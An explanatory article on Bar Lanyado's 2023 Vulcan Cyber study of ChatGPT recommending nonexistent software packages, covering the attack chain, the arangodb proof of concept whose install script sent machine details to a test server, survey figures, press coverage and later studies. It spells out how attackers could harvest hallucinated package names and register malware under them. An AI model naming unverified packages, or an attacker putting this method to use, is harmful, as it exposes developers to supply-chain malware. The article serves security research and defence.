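# Bar Lanyado's 2023 Vulcan Cyber study of ChatGPT recommending nonexistent software packages

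## What did the study warn of, and how would the attack work?

*Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* is a study by the security researcher Bar Lanyado, with contributions from Ortal Keizman and Yair Divinsky. Lanyado worked in Voyager18, the research team of the security company Vulcan Cyber, which published the study on its blog on 6 June 2023. Programmers often ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to recommend ready-made software packages for a job, and Lanyado found that it sometimes named packages that did not exist. An attacker could look for such names, publish harmful software under one of them and wait for ChatGPT to recommend it to somebody else.

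Lanyado used the term "AI package hallucination" for both the fault and the attack, and Divinsky (2023), in *OWASP Top 10 LLM risks*, credited him with the discovery. The study's central claim is that "attackers can easily use ChatGPT to help them spread malicious packages". Lanyado offered this as an early warning and reported no real attack of this kind. The post also advertises a webinar and closes by inviting readers to book a demo of Vulcan's product. Such promotion is ordinary in security vendors' research and doesn't make the finding wrong, but it is a reason to read the word "easily" with some care.

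### Packages, registries and hallucination

A package is a bundle of reusable code that does a particular job, such as running a web server or exchanging data with a database. Its author uploads it to a public collection called a registry, and other programmers install it by typing one command that includes the package's name. The study dealt with two registries: npm, for JavaScript and Node.js (the software that runs JavaScript outside a web browser), and PyPI, for Python. Packages rely on other packages, so one command usually installs many. According to ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, a programmer who installs express, a popular package for building web servers, gets 68 packages.

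Anyone can upload a package under an unused name, and Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Package Hallucinations* that these uploads are anonymous and get no rigorous oversight. A programmer who installs a malicious package can lose data before ever using the package, because some packages run code during installation. npm has supported install scripts, small programs that can run automatically when a package is installed, since its earliest days. Cisco Talos, a security research group, warns that some Python packages contain a setup file that also runs automatically.

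ChatGPT uses a large language model, which learns from a vast body of text how words tend to follow one another and writes by choosing likely continuations. This process does not check package names against a registry. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for output that reads well but is false. Lanyado's team had already seen ChatGPT produce web addresses, references and code functions that did not exist.

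A reader will paste an invented package name into a command, whereas an invented reference may mislead but does no damage until the reader acts on it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a later test of newer models, describes the invented package name as "an installation request rather than a textual claim". While the name is unregistered, the command only returns an error, because the registry has nothing to send. The danger begins when somebody registers the name.

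### Older attacks on package names

Attackers were exploiting package names long before ChatGPT. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a misspelling of a real package's name and waits for someone to make that typo. ENISA gives the example of crossenv, a malicious npm package whose name matched the popular cross-env except for the missing hyphen.

Dependency confusion is an attack on the many companies that keep internal packages in a private registry under names that nobody has registered publicly. If an attacker registers one of those names on the public registry and gives the package a high version number, the company's tools may fetch the public package instead of the internal one. Alex Birsan disclosed the technique in February 2021 in *Dependency Confusion*. The programmer Simon Willison (2021) noted at the time that Birsan had earned more than $130,000 in rewards for it from well-known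 companies.

These attacks differ in where the attacker gets the package name. Typosquatting relies on typing mistakes, and dependency confusion requires some knowledge of a company's internal package names. In Lanyado's attack, the chatbot supplies the name and also recommends the package to the victim. SLSA (2024), an industry project on software supply chain security, treats hallucinated names as another source of names for squatters, alongside names that are popular in other languages' registries.

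Lanyado thought the new attack would be harder to detect than typosquatting or masquerading (passing a package off as a known one), which he called "suspicious and already detectable". He didn't explain why, but a registry can compare new names with those of popular packages and reject any that are too similar. An invented name may not resemble any existing one, so this check could miss it.

npm's own documentation partly supports Lanyado. *Threats and Mitigations* says that npm can detect and block typosquats but cannot detect dependency confusion, so attacks that evade name checks were not new in 2023. npm also scans packages for known malicious content and runs them to look for suspicious behaviour, and neither check depends on the package's name. Lanyado's point therefore holds for package names, but it doesn't show that the malicious code is any harder to find.

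### The attack in order

The attacker asks ChatGPT for a package that solves a common programming problem, then looks up each recommended package in the registry. If one is missing, the attacker registers the name and uploads a malicious package under it. Another user with a similar problem then asks ChatGPT, gets the same name and installs the package. The attacker never has to contact the victim or break into ChatGPT. Spracklen and colleagues compare the economics to phishing, where a small outlay can do a lot of damage.

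Registering the name also removes the victim's best clue, because the install command no longer fails and anyone who checks whether the package exists will find that it does. Lanyado advised developers to also check the package's creation date, number of downloads, comments and any attached notes. A new package with almost no users ought to raise doubts.

A patient attacker can get round some of that. Lanyado told the security news site Dark Reading that a clever attacker might build a working library, so that several people would use it before anyone noticed. Urgent Communications reproduced part of the Dark Reading article as *ChatGPT hallucinations open developers to supply-chain malware attacks*. SLSA describes a related trick, in which the squatter publishes a clean package and adds the harmful code in a later update.

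The attack works only if ChatGPT repeats the invented name to somebody else and that person installs the package, and the attacker controls neither step. Lanyado describes the first step loosely, saying in one place that the victim asks ChatGPT "the same question" as the attacker and in another "a similar question". Few strangers will type the attacker's exact words, so the reach of the attack depends on whether ChatGPT gives the same invented name when the question is phrased differently.

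### The arangodb demonstration

The researchers demonstrated the whole attack themselves in a harmless test, known as a proof of concept, using GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Playing the attacker, they asked how to connect ArangoDB, a real database, to Node.js and requested an npm install command as the answer. They sent the question through ChatGPT's API, which lets a program query the model automatically. When they asked a second question, ChatGPT recommended a package named arangodb, which did not exist on npm.

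So the researchers wrote a package and published it. It contained a script that npm would run before installing it. The script sent a server, which stood in for the attacker's, the machine's network name, the package's name and the full path of the folder that held the package's file. This was enough to prove that outside code had run on the machine. A criminal could have used the same method to steal passwords.

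The researchers then simulated a victim who asked ChatGPT a similar question, received the recommendation for arangodb and ran the install command, which now worked. The report from the victim's machine reached the server.

The package this user needed was arangojs, ArangoDB's official Node.js client on npm. The invented name, arangodb, was close to the real one, and the mistake is unsurprising because the question already contained the database's name. *Importing Phantoms* (2025), a later study of the same fault, separates *induced* hallucinations, where the user asks for a nonexistent package by name, from *natural* ones, where the model comes up with the name itself. The arangodb case is borderline, but it counts as natural because the question named a database and not a package.

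The demonstration package, arangodb, is also an awkward example of an attack that existing checks would overlook. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* describes typosquats as names one or two edits away from a legitimate package, and arangodb is two letters away from arangojs. By that measure, arangodb was a typosquat that a chatbot recommended. npm still accepted it, which suggests that "already detectable" overstated the registry's defences.

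The demonstration proves that the chain can be completed once. The post shows a single victim's conversation in which ChatGPT gave the name again, but doesn't include how many attempts that took. The researchers also didn't pick arangodb at random. Their wider survey had found more than 50 nonexistent npm packages, and a demonstration needs only one that works. Other teams later measured how often invented names recur.

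The demonstration is even less informative about real developers, because the person who ran the install command was a researcher who knew what was in the package. A working programmer might have noticed that arangodb was brand new, or might already have known about arangojs. A hurried one might have pasted the command without checking the package.

One part of the demonstration has since become harder to repeat. GitHub, which owns npm, announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) that version 12 of the npm tool no longer runs a package's install scripts unless the user allows them. Under that default, the researchers' script would not have run automatically. A malicious package could still do harm later, when the programmer's own software loaded it.

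The name arangodb is no longer available on npm. According to Socket, which monitors packages for threats, npm's security team removed a package with malicious code and left a placeholder under that name. Snyk's *arangodb* page dates the placeholder to 28 October 2024. Neither company says who published the removed package, so it may have been Vulcan's or someone else's. Socket's *arangoql* page records a second harmless demonstration involving ArangoDB, in which the author published a package under another invented name to make the same point.

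### Why ChatGPT recommended missing packages

Lanyado gave two explanations for why ChatGPT recommended nonexistent packages. First, GPT-3.5 was trained on text gathered up to September 2021, about 21 months before the study appeared, so ChatGPT might recommend a package that had since disappeared. Second, ChatGPT might take the name of a project on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code, and offer it as a package name because it looked reasonable.

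Lanyado used the term "AI package hallucination" both for recommendations that were once correct but whose packages have since been removed and for recommendations of packages that never existed. His test could not distinguish the two because it checked only whether the registry held the name at the time, and his term "unpublished" covers both. The difference may not matter to an attacker, provided the registry lets a new owner take over an abandoned name. It matters more to anyone trying to fix the problem, because newer training data would eliminate many recommendations of removed packages but do little about names ChatGPT made up. Old tutorials and code may also still refer to a removed package, in which case whoever takes over its name could reach people who have never used ChatGPT.

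*Importing Phantoms* defines hallucination more carefully, reserving the term for packages "on which the model could not have been trained". It counts a name if the registry does not hold it or if somebody first registered it after the model's training data ended. The arangodb package existed when the simulated victim asked, but if the researchers were the first to register it, GPT-3.5 could not have learned about it, and the recommendation was still a hallucination under the second condition. A package that was on npm in 2020 and gone by 2023 is harder to classify, because the registry no longer holds it but the model could have learned about it. On a strict reading, some of what Lanyado called hallucination may have been outdated advice.

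Lanyado did not say which explanation applied to arangodb, and he gave no history of the name. Guesswork seems more likely, because the name was in the question.

Later work also suggests that models guess at package names. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) describes asking Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, for Python packages that work with the tools of ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre. The model returned real packages, including cffi and iris, along with ecmwfr and pyeawr, which the paper classes as nonexistent. The paper concludes that ignorance alone doesn't explain the error, because the model could name some valid packages but failed to separate them from plausible-sounding names. A model with up-to-date training data could fail in the same way.

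## How were the questions asked and counted, and what do the figures mean?

The survey behind the arangodb demonstration found more than 150 missing packages. Lanyado described it in a few paragraphs of the same post, giving its goal as "to find unpublished packages recommended for use by ChatGPT". This goal is narrower than measuring how often ChatGPT gets package names wrong, and it shaped how the team asked its questions and the figures it obtained.

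### The method

The questions came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The team chose more than 40 subjects. Some were general tasks, such as mathematics, parsing (breaking data into parts that a program can use) and scraping (collecting data from web pages). Others were particular technologies, such as Flask, ArangoDB and Istio. The team took the first 100 questions on each subject, filtered them by programming language (Node.js, Python or Go) and kept only the "how to" questions.

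Lanyado reported results for 428 questions, about a tenth of the 4,000 that 40 subjects with 100 questions each would make. He didn't say how many came from each subject, so a few subjects with awkward package names could have strongly affected the total.

The team sent each question to ChatGPT through its API, then asked for more packages that would also solve the problem. They saved the conversations and took the package names from the install commands in them. Then they checked whether each package existed. If it didn't, they tried to publish it themselves.

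Taking names from install commands was a sound choice, because code refers to a package by its import name, which can differ from its name in the registry. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of google.protobuf, a valid Python import but not a valid package name. Counting imports can therefore make correct code look like a hallucination. A recheck in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, and this confusion was the largest single cause. Modules that come with Python, such as os and json, are not on PyPI, and *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that counting them as missing had inflated Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. Lanyado's method should have avoided most of these errors, although ChatGPT could still have written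 an install command for a module that needs no installing.

Lanyado's demonstration question asked for the package as an npm install command. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) found in *We Have a Package for You!* that only 7% of model outputs contained an install command when the prompt didn't ask for one. Lanyado's survey questions probably included a similar request, though he doesn't say so. If they did, ChatGPT had to name a package even where a few lines of ordinary code would have solved the problem.

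### The results

| Language | Questions asked | Questions with at least one unpublished package | Share of questions | Unpublished packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node.js | 201 | more than 40 | about 20% | more than 50 |
| Python | 227 | more than 80 | about 35% | more than 100 |
| Both | 428 | more than 120 | about 28% | more than 150 |

Lanyado gave counts for each language but no percentages. The shares and the bottom row come from dividing and adding his figures, and they are all lower bounds because he wrote "more than" each time. If he rounded down to the nearest ten, the true counts were at most 49 for Node.js and 89 for Python. The shares would then be at most 24% and 39%, or 32% for both languages combined.

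ChatGPT recommended about five unpublished packages for every four affected questions, so most of the affected conversations probably contained just one. This is a rough estimate, because Lanyado didn't say whether a name that came up in several conversations counted once or several times.

### Share of questions and share of packages

The 35% figure for Python is the share of questions for which ChatGPT named at least one nonexistent package, not the share of named packages that didn't exist. For example, if 100 questions each produced six package names, and 35 of the answers included exactly one nonexistent package, the rate would be 35% by question but just under 6% by package named (35 of 600).

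The gap between the two rates depends largely on how many packages ChatGPT names in each conversation. If each conversation contains *k* packages, and each package has the same independent chance *p* of being missing, the question-level rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 7%, the question-level rate is about 20% with three packages per conversation and about 35% with six.

Lanyado didn't report how many packages ChatGPT named in total, so nobody can calculate, for either Node.js or Python, what share of its mentions were of nonexistent packages. ChatGPT could have been equally accurate in both languages but named twice as many packages for Python. There is no evidence that it did, but the study's figures can't rule this out.

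There is no standard way to convert the share of package names that are invented into the share of responses that contain an invented name. Liu and colleagues measured both on the same runs of about 1,000 responses. DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model, invented 8.39% of the packages it named, and 11.60% of its responses contained at least one invented name. CodeLlama, another programming model, invented 6.27% of the packages it named, but only 2.70% of its responses contained an invented name, because all 63 invented names came from about 27 responses.

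The choice of rate can change which model looks best. Of the five models tested in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest mention-level rate and the lowest question-level rate, mainly because it declined to answer or gave no usable code on almost a third of the prompts.

Mention-level rates also come in two versions, and Djire and colleagues report both. One pools the packages from all the answers and takes the share that are missing. The other takes the share of missing packages in each answer and averages those shares. If one answer names ten packages, five of them missing, and another names a single real package, the pooled rate is 5 out of 11, or 45%, while the average of the two shares, 50% and 0%, is 25%.

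Spracklen and colleagues compared their own mention-level rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the rates from a larger study that Lanyado published in March 2024, and noted that Lanyado's were four to six times higher. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado's article on the later study, doesn't define its percentages, but it describes his 2023 result as a share of questions. If the later percentages are also shares of questions, some of the gap exists because the two studies counted different things.

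### The follow-up question

The team always asked ChatGPT for more packages after its first answer, so each conversation had two answers that could include a nonexistent package. On the most natural reading of the post, the team counted a question as affected if either answer included one.

The second request was probably harder to answer well, too. ChatGPT had presumably already named the best-known packages, and some problems have only one or two suitable ones. Spracklen and colleagues found that models which recommended a wider range of packages also hallucinated more, but this is only indirect support because it compares different models. Even if accuracy stays the same, though, extra names raise the question-level rate. In the calculation above, going from three packages to six raised it from 20% to 35%.

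Lanyado did not report the two answers separately, which would have shown the size of this effect. In the demonstration, the name arangodb appeared in the reply to the attacker's second question.

Lanyado writes in his post that the team used the API to imitate an attacker who wants to find as many nonexistent packages as possible in the shortest time. Such an attacker has no reason to stop at the first answer and cares more about the length of the list than about any percentage, so the extra prompting is realistic for that purpose.

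Asking ChatGPT for more packages is less realistic for a victim than for an attacker. Many users will take a package from the first answer and never see the names that ChatGPT produces only when asked for more. So the survey gives a reasonable idea of how quickly an attacker could collect candidate names, but the 28% is not the chance that an ordinary question leads to a nonexistent package.

Because the study used "how to" questions, which invite a package as the answer, its rate was probably higher than it would be for programming questions in general. The questions were also popular, which may have lowered the rate, because the models that Spracklen and colleagues tested made more package errors on recent topics than on older ones. The post doesn't show which effect was larger.

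### Missing details

Lanyado reported no repeat runs. ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so asking the same 428 questions again would have produced somewhat different counts. This gap is more serious for the attack itself, which depends on ChatGPT repeating a name. Lanyado told the security news site SC Media that it was "very concerning how repetitive its answers are", but he gave no figure. He did test repetition in his 2024 study, where he took 20 questions that had produced hallucinated packages and asked each model every question 100 times.

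Lanyado also didn't report the temperature, a setting that API users can adjust to control how random the model's answers are. Spracklen and colleagues found that raising it from 0 to 1 made little difference to OpenAI's models, but that GPT-3.5 hallucinated almost a third of its packages at the maximum of 2. The omission matters little if Lanyado used an ordinary setting, as he probably did. He didn't say whether the model had any standing instructions either. In 2024 he used a default prompt that told the models to admit when they didn't know an answer, which he expected to make hallucinations harder to obtain.

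Lanyado didn't publish the questions, and arangodb is the only missing package he named, so other researchers can't rerun the survey or check the lookups. Withholding the names is reasonable because a public list would tell attackers what to register. Spracklen and colleagues kept their list private for the same reason and offered it to verified researchers on request. That reason applies less to the questions, which came from a public website, and Spracklen and colleagues promised to release theirs.

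The study reports no results for Go. Lanyado named it as one of the three languages used to filter the questions, but wrote a few paragraphs later that the research covered Node.js and Python, without explaining the change. His 2024 study did test Go, which has no central registry. Many of the invented Go package names pointed to web domains or user accounts that already belonged to someone, so an attacker could not have claimed them.

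### What "unpublished" counts

Lanyado's totals may include removed packages as well as invented ones, because "unpublished" covers both. Later studies, which used different questions, suggest that few had been removed. Spracklen and colleagues compared more than 76,000 hallucinated Python names with 12,871 packages that had disappeared from PyPI and found only 133 matches, or 0.17% of the names. For npm, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* lists 15 names of withdrawn packages and 536 that the models had invented.

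The check could also miss hallucinations. If ChatGPT invented a name that somebody had already registered, the lookup would find a package and the name would pass as real. Spracklen and colleagues called their own rates a lower bound for this reason, and Lanyado's rates are also a lower bound.

A bigger uncertainty is how many of the 150 or more names an attacker could have used. Lanyado wrote that the team tried to publish the missing packages, but he described only one success, arangodb. He did not say how many attempts the team made, or how many succeeded or were refused.

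Registries refuse some names. PyPI, for example, has a list of prohibited names and treats some spelling variants as the same name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reports that PyPI's security team was sent more than 100 invented names and replied that outsiders could register 41 of them. Socket reviewed 18 npm names from the same research and judged 12 to be open to registration. Five newer models had all invented these names, so the proportions may not carry over to ChatGPT in 2023. But they show that the number of missing packages can be well above the number an attacker could register. Even if only a third of 150 missing packages could be registered, an attacker would have about 50 names to try.

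### 428 questions or 457?

Looking back on the survey in March 2024, Lanyado wrote that he had asked GPT-3.5 turbo 457 questions, on over 40 subjects and in two programming languages, and that the model had recommended at least one hallucinated package for "almost 30%" of them. The 201 and 227 questions in the original post add up to 428, 29 fewer than the later total. Lanyado doesn't explain the difference in either article.

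The percentage doesn't show which total is right, because 128 affected questions would be just under 30% of 428, and 136 would be just under 30% of 457. The original counts of "more than 40" and "more than 80" are too imprecise to rule out either.

The later account also describes the packages as ones "that attackers could use for malicious purposes". In 2023 Lanyado counted packages that were missing from the registry, but did not say how many of them were available for anyone to register. The original counts are better to cite because they are separate for the two languages and show only that the packages were missing.

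## How did the press and the security field report the study?

Most news coverage in June 2023 reported Lanyado's warning but not his survey results. SiliconANGLE's *New report warns of cybersecurity risks in generative AI technology* (2023) came out on the same day as the post and named no researcher. Infosecurity Magazine's *New ChatGPT Attack Technique Spreads Malicious Packages*, also from that day, correctly credited Lanyado and his two contributors and described the arangodb demonstration. Elizabeth Montalbano's article for Dark Reading left out the figures, as did SC Media and Security Boulevard's *ChatGPT Spreads Malicious Packages in AI Package Hallucination Attack*. TechNewsWorld's *AI ‘Hallucinations’ Can Become an Enterprise Security Nightmare* described the method, from the Stack Overflow questions to the attempts to publish missing packages, but not the results.

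These six articles reported that ChatGPT could invent a package, but not how often it had done so. SC Media and Security Boulevard both repeated Lanyado's claim that attackers could "easily" use ChatGPT this way, without giving figures readers could use to judge it.

### Errors in the figures

Three outlets gave numbers, and each got something wrong. Search Engine Journal's *Researchers Warn That ChatGPT Can Be Used To Spread Malicious Code* had a section headed "Up to 35% of ChatGPT Code Packages Were Hallucinated", but the 35% is a share of Python questions, not of packages. The article also reported 40 Node.js questions and 80 Python questions as 40 and 80 packages. It then added that the totals "were even higher" and quoted the passage from Lanyado's post that gives the correct figures.

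Techopedia's *ChatGPT at Risk* reported that "approximately 100" of more than 400 answers included a nonexistent package. Lanyado's counts add up to more than 120, so the article understated how often ChatGPT made this mistake.

iTnews' *ChatGPT can help software supply-chain attackers* reported 40 affected answers for Node.js, where Lanyado had written "more than 40", and gave no such count for Python. Its readers therefore couldn't tell that Python had the higher rate. iTnews also credited the research to Ortal Keizman and Yair Divinsky and left out Lanyado, the lead researcher. A summary of Lanyado's post on Vulcan's own website begins with the two contributors' names, which may be how the mistake arose.

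### A staged attack reported as a real one

Techopedia made a worse mistake when it described an "ongoing cyberattack". The only attack in the study was the researchers' own demonstration. Techopedia seems to have garbled a comment by Melissa Bischoping, director of endpoint security research at the security company Tanium. SC Media and Security Boulevard reported that she advised developers not to import code directly from public repositories "such as those used in the example attack". Techopedia paraphrased this as a warning that the repositories "have been compromised in the ongoing cyberattack".

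Other outlets also implied that attackers were already using the technique, though less misleadingly. Security Boulevard's headline was in the present tense, as if ChatGPT were already spreading malicious packages, although the article described a proof of concept. Tech.co called the technique a "new scam". When ITPro covered Lanyado's 2024 follow-up study, its headline was *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages*, but the article opened by describing only "a potential path for hackers". Lanyado had been more careful in 2023, telling SC Media that similar techniques "could be used in the wild".

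Henrik Plate, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, noted in TechNewsWorld that malicious packages containing code that attackers had generated with ChatGPT had already turned up on PyPI and npm. He didn't suggest that ChatGPT had invented the packages' names or recommended them to anyone.

### Outside experts

Bischoping thought the use of ChatGPT to deliver malicious packages was new, but pointed out that attackers had long compromised software through third-party libraries. The history of typosquatting and dependency confusion supports that distinction. She advised companies to test any code before running it and to keep private copies. If a company's tools install only from a store of approved packages, a command to install an invented package will fail even after an attacker has registered its name publicly. However, somebody has to review each new package.

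Jossef Harush, head of software supply chain security at Checkmarx, blamed developers' habits more than ChatGPT. He told TechNewsWorld that "the culture of copy-paste-execute is dangerous". Looking up a package's name before installing it would help less once an attacker had registered that name.

Dan Lorenc, chief executive of Chainguard, wanted signed packages, which let developers verify who published the code, and suppliers that developers can trust. He called these "the only real long-term prevention mechanisms". Signatures alone would not have protected developers in the arangodb case, because an attacker can sign a malicious package too, and developers would still have to know that ArangoDB's makers publish arangojs and that a stranger published arangodb. A trusted supplier would help more, since it could refuse to distribute the stranger's package.

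Bud Broomhead, chief executive of Viakoo, hoped that the early warning would give AI companies time to tune their models against the attack. He noted that ChatGPT had written malware on request a few months earlier and that getting it to do so had since become much harder. The comparison is weak because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not protect a user who asks an innocent question and needs a correct answer. Lanyado told SC Media that it was "reassuring" how hard AI companies were working to reduce hallucinations.

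The experts assumed that ChatGPT would keep giving the same invented package names, though Lanyado had not measured how often it repeated them. Daniel Kennedy of 451 Research, a market research firm, told TechNewsWorld that an attacker could have a malicious package "continually recommended to developers".

The coverage also contained less independent comment than the number of articles suggests. Bischoping's remarks appeared in four outlets and Broomhead's in three, often word for word. Security Boulevard and Techopedia both used a four-step explanation from Craig Jones of the security company Ontinue. The experts' companies had probably sent prepared statements to several newsrooms. None of the experts said they had repeated Lanyado's test, and most worked for companies that sell security products. Dark Reading mentioned that some experts thought people were overhyping ChatGPT's security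 risks, but did not name them.

Security companies also wrote about the attack. Darktrace's *AI tools open doors for threat actors* warned that one infected developer at an online software provider could pass malicious code to many customers, and explained how Darktrace's products might detect the attack. Trend Micro's *The Mirage of AI Programming* examined a missing package that had come up in ChatGPT conversations from September 2023 and cautioned that wrong answers can have causes other than hallucination.

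### MITRE and OWASP

MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, also included the study in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that security teams use to plan their defences. PromptRiskDB's *ChatGPT Package Hallucination* reproduces the ATLAS case study, which credits Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security, the company Lanyado joined next. MITRE classes the case as an "exercise", its label for research rather than a real attack. The case study uses the example of huggingface-cli, an invented Python package from the 2024 follow-up, rather than arangodb.

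ATLAS also lists publishing hallucinated names as a distinct attack technique. PromptRiskDB gives the technique's status as "demonstrated". MITRE's definition is broader than Lanyado's and also covers invented web addresses, company names and email addresses that an attacker could take over.

PromptRiskDB lists several countermeasures for the earlier step, in which the attacker searches for invented package names. One is to limit how many questions a user can ask the model. That limit would have to be very tight, because Lanyado needed only 856 requests (428 questions with one follow-up each) to find more than 150 nonexistent packages, and an attacker could spread that many over several accounts or a few weeks.

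The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main security risks in applications that use language models. OWASP (2023) released a draft on 1 July, less than four weeks after Lanyado's post. Its entry on overreliance did not mention packages. Version 1.0, available in an online copy titled *LLM09*, added a scenario in which a model suggests a nonexistent package and a developer unknowingly builds a malicious package into a company's software. OWASP kept the scenario in version 1.1, from October 2023, and listed Vulcan's post among the references.

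In the next edition, OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* cites Lanyado's 2024 follow-up instead of the Vulcan post. OWASP also rewrote the scenario. The 2023 version didn't explain how a malicious package came to have the name the model suggested. In the 2025 version, attackers test coding assistants to find "commonly hallucinated package names" and then register them. Lanyado described the same attack in 2023, but with less emphasis on how often a name recurs.

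OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its LLM Top 10 in August 2026. Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). A vote among practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking and 7,714 recorded incidents for the rest, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data.

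The rise is weak evidence about invented packages, because the category covers any false output that people or software might act on. Invicti's example is a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent security flaw and wastes an engineer's afternoon.

### Incident databases

MITRE's label of "exercise" describes the research more accurately than two databases of AI incidents do. *Incident 731* in the AI Incident Database is dated 1 December 2023, the month Lanyado uploaded huggingface-cli as a test. The entry collects three articles from The Register and one from BleepingComputer, and its editor's note links to the 2024 follow-up but not to the Vulcan post. It is therefore a record of the later experiment, not the June 2023 study.

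The entry also lists Lanyado among those who allegedly deployed the AI system. It lists Alibaba, which had put huggingface-cli in its installation instructions, among those harmed. An earlier version in the AI Incident Database called the case "an example of harm" despite "the framing of it as an experiment", and referred to "potential malware". But according to MITRE's account, the package was empty. It could have confused people who wanted the real tool, but it could not have stolen their data.

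The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news about AI. Its entry *AI Hallucinations Exploited to Spread Malware* (2025) classed one article as an "incident", the category for harm that has happened, rather than a "hazard". The entry's stated reason was that invented package names lead to "direct harm", but it cited research on how often models hallucinate and examples of how the attack works. Counts from such databases can therefore include attacks that only researchers have carried out.

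### A new name, and the fate of the post

In April 2025 the attack, which Lanyado had called "AI package hallucination", got another name, "slopsquatting". The word blends "slop", slang for poor AI output, with "typosquatting". One version of entry 731 in the AI Incident Database credits it to Seth Michael Larson of the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the Python language. The term spread quickly, and the OECD entry lists an Infosecurity Magazine headline that used it on 14 April.

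Academic researchers kept most of Lanyado's wording for the mistake. Spracklen and colleagues use the term "package hallucinations", though they compared their results with his 2024 follow-up.

The follow-up has displaced the original partly because Lanyado changed employers. When he published the follow-up at Lasso Security in March 2024, he described the first study as work from his time at Vulcan Cyber. Tenable, a larger security company, bought Vulcan in early 2025. The writer Gwern Branwen's website has a full archived copy of the 2023 post, with Lanyado's byline and the original counts. OWASP's 2023 reference links to Vulcan's own site.

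## Have later tests and real attacks borne out the warning?

Later tests have found that language models still invent package names and repeat enough of them to be useful to an attacker, as Lanyado warned. There is much less evidence of real harm. Attackers have published malware under names that models suggest, but no well-documented case includes a victim who installed it on a model's advice.

### Lanyado's 2024 follow-up

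For his March 2024 follow-up at Lasso Security, Lanyado tested four models on more than 100 subjects and added Go, .NET and Ruby to the original Node.js and Python. The number of questions is unclear because Lanyado writes that he collected 2,500 and kept only the "how to" ones, but then gives the number of "how to" questions as 47,803.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
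| GPT-3.5 | 22.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4 | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| Coral (Cohere) | 29.1% | 24.2% |
| Gemini Pro (Google) | 64.5% | 14% |

The hallucination rates are probably percentages of questions, as in 2023. GPT-3.5's rate was somewhat lower than the "almost 30%" in the first survey, but Lanyado had changed the languages and the instructions, so the model itself may not have improved.

Lanyado got the repeatability figures by asking 20 of the questions 100 times each, but he doesn't say exactly how he calculated them. If 13.6% is the chance that GPT-3.5 gives the same invented name again, about one in seven people asking that question would see the attacker's package. If ten people asked, the chance that at least one would see it would be about 77%.

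When Spracklen and colleagues repeated a prompt, about 45% of the invented package names came back every time, which puts the average chance of a repeat at roughly twice Lanyado's highest figure. But both teams repeated their questions word for word, which few real victims would do.

An attacker could not have used every invented name in the 2024 survey. Many of the .NET names were unavailable because the .NET registry reserves prefixes such as Microsoft and Google for their owners. Many of the Go names were unusable too. However, all four models had 215 invented names in common, so a single malicious package could sometimes reach users of several chatbots.

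### The huggingface-cli test

Lanyado uploaded the empty huggingface-cli package to see whether anyone would install it. He also uploaded a package with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. After three months he counted more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads of huggingface-cli. Other reports of the test put the figure at more than 15,000.

Lanyado proved that an empty package with the right name can attract thousands of downloads, but not that a model caused them. A person could easily guess that the package is called huggingface-cli, because users type that command to run a real tool made by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The security company Aikido's later statement that "Lanyado proved this strategy works" therefore goes further than his evidence.

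Some of the downloads may also have come from people following written instructions. Lanyado found that several large companies, including Alibaba, used or recommended the package in their code repositories. Anyone who followed those instructions would have downloaded it without asking a chatbot. Automated builds can also download the same package repeatedly, so 30,000 downloads could come from far fewer users. The nonsense-named control helps to exclude downloads by scanners, but not by people who guessed the package's name or found it in Alibaba's instructions, since nobody would have found the control in either way.

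### Newer models

Spracklen and colleagues' 2024 tests, the baseline for later measurements, covered 16 models and 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models, which anyone can download and run, invented 21.7%.

Aleksandr Churilov, an independent researcher, put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. About half of the 39,969 prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the rest. Each model answered each prompt once, but five answers went missing, leaving 199,840.

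In November, Churilov looked up the suspect names on the live registries, using two methods and repeating the lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counted as invented if it was missing every time, or if somebody had registered it only after the model produced it. Invented names made up between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages the models named. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of all answers contained at least one.

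These rates are no better than the best rate in 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo invented 3.59% of its packages. The clearest change is among open models, though the test included only one, DeepSeek V3.2. It invented 4.8% of its packages, about the same as the commercial models. Churilov cautions that smaller open models may still invent packages at rates like those of 2024.

Even this comparison is imperfect. Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model to list suitable packages, whereas Churilov counted only those in the original answer. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates look better than they are.

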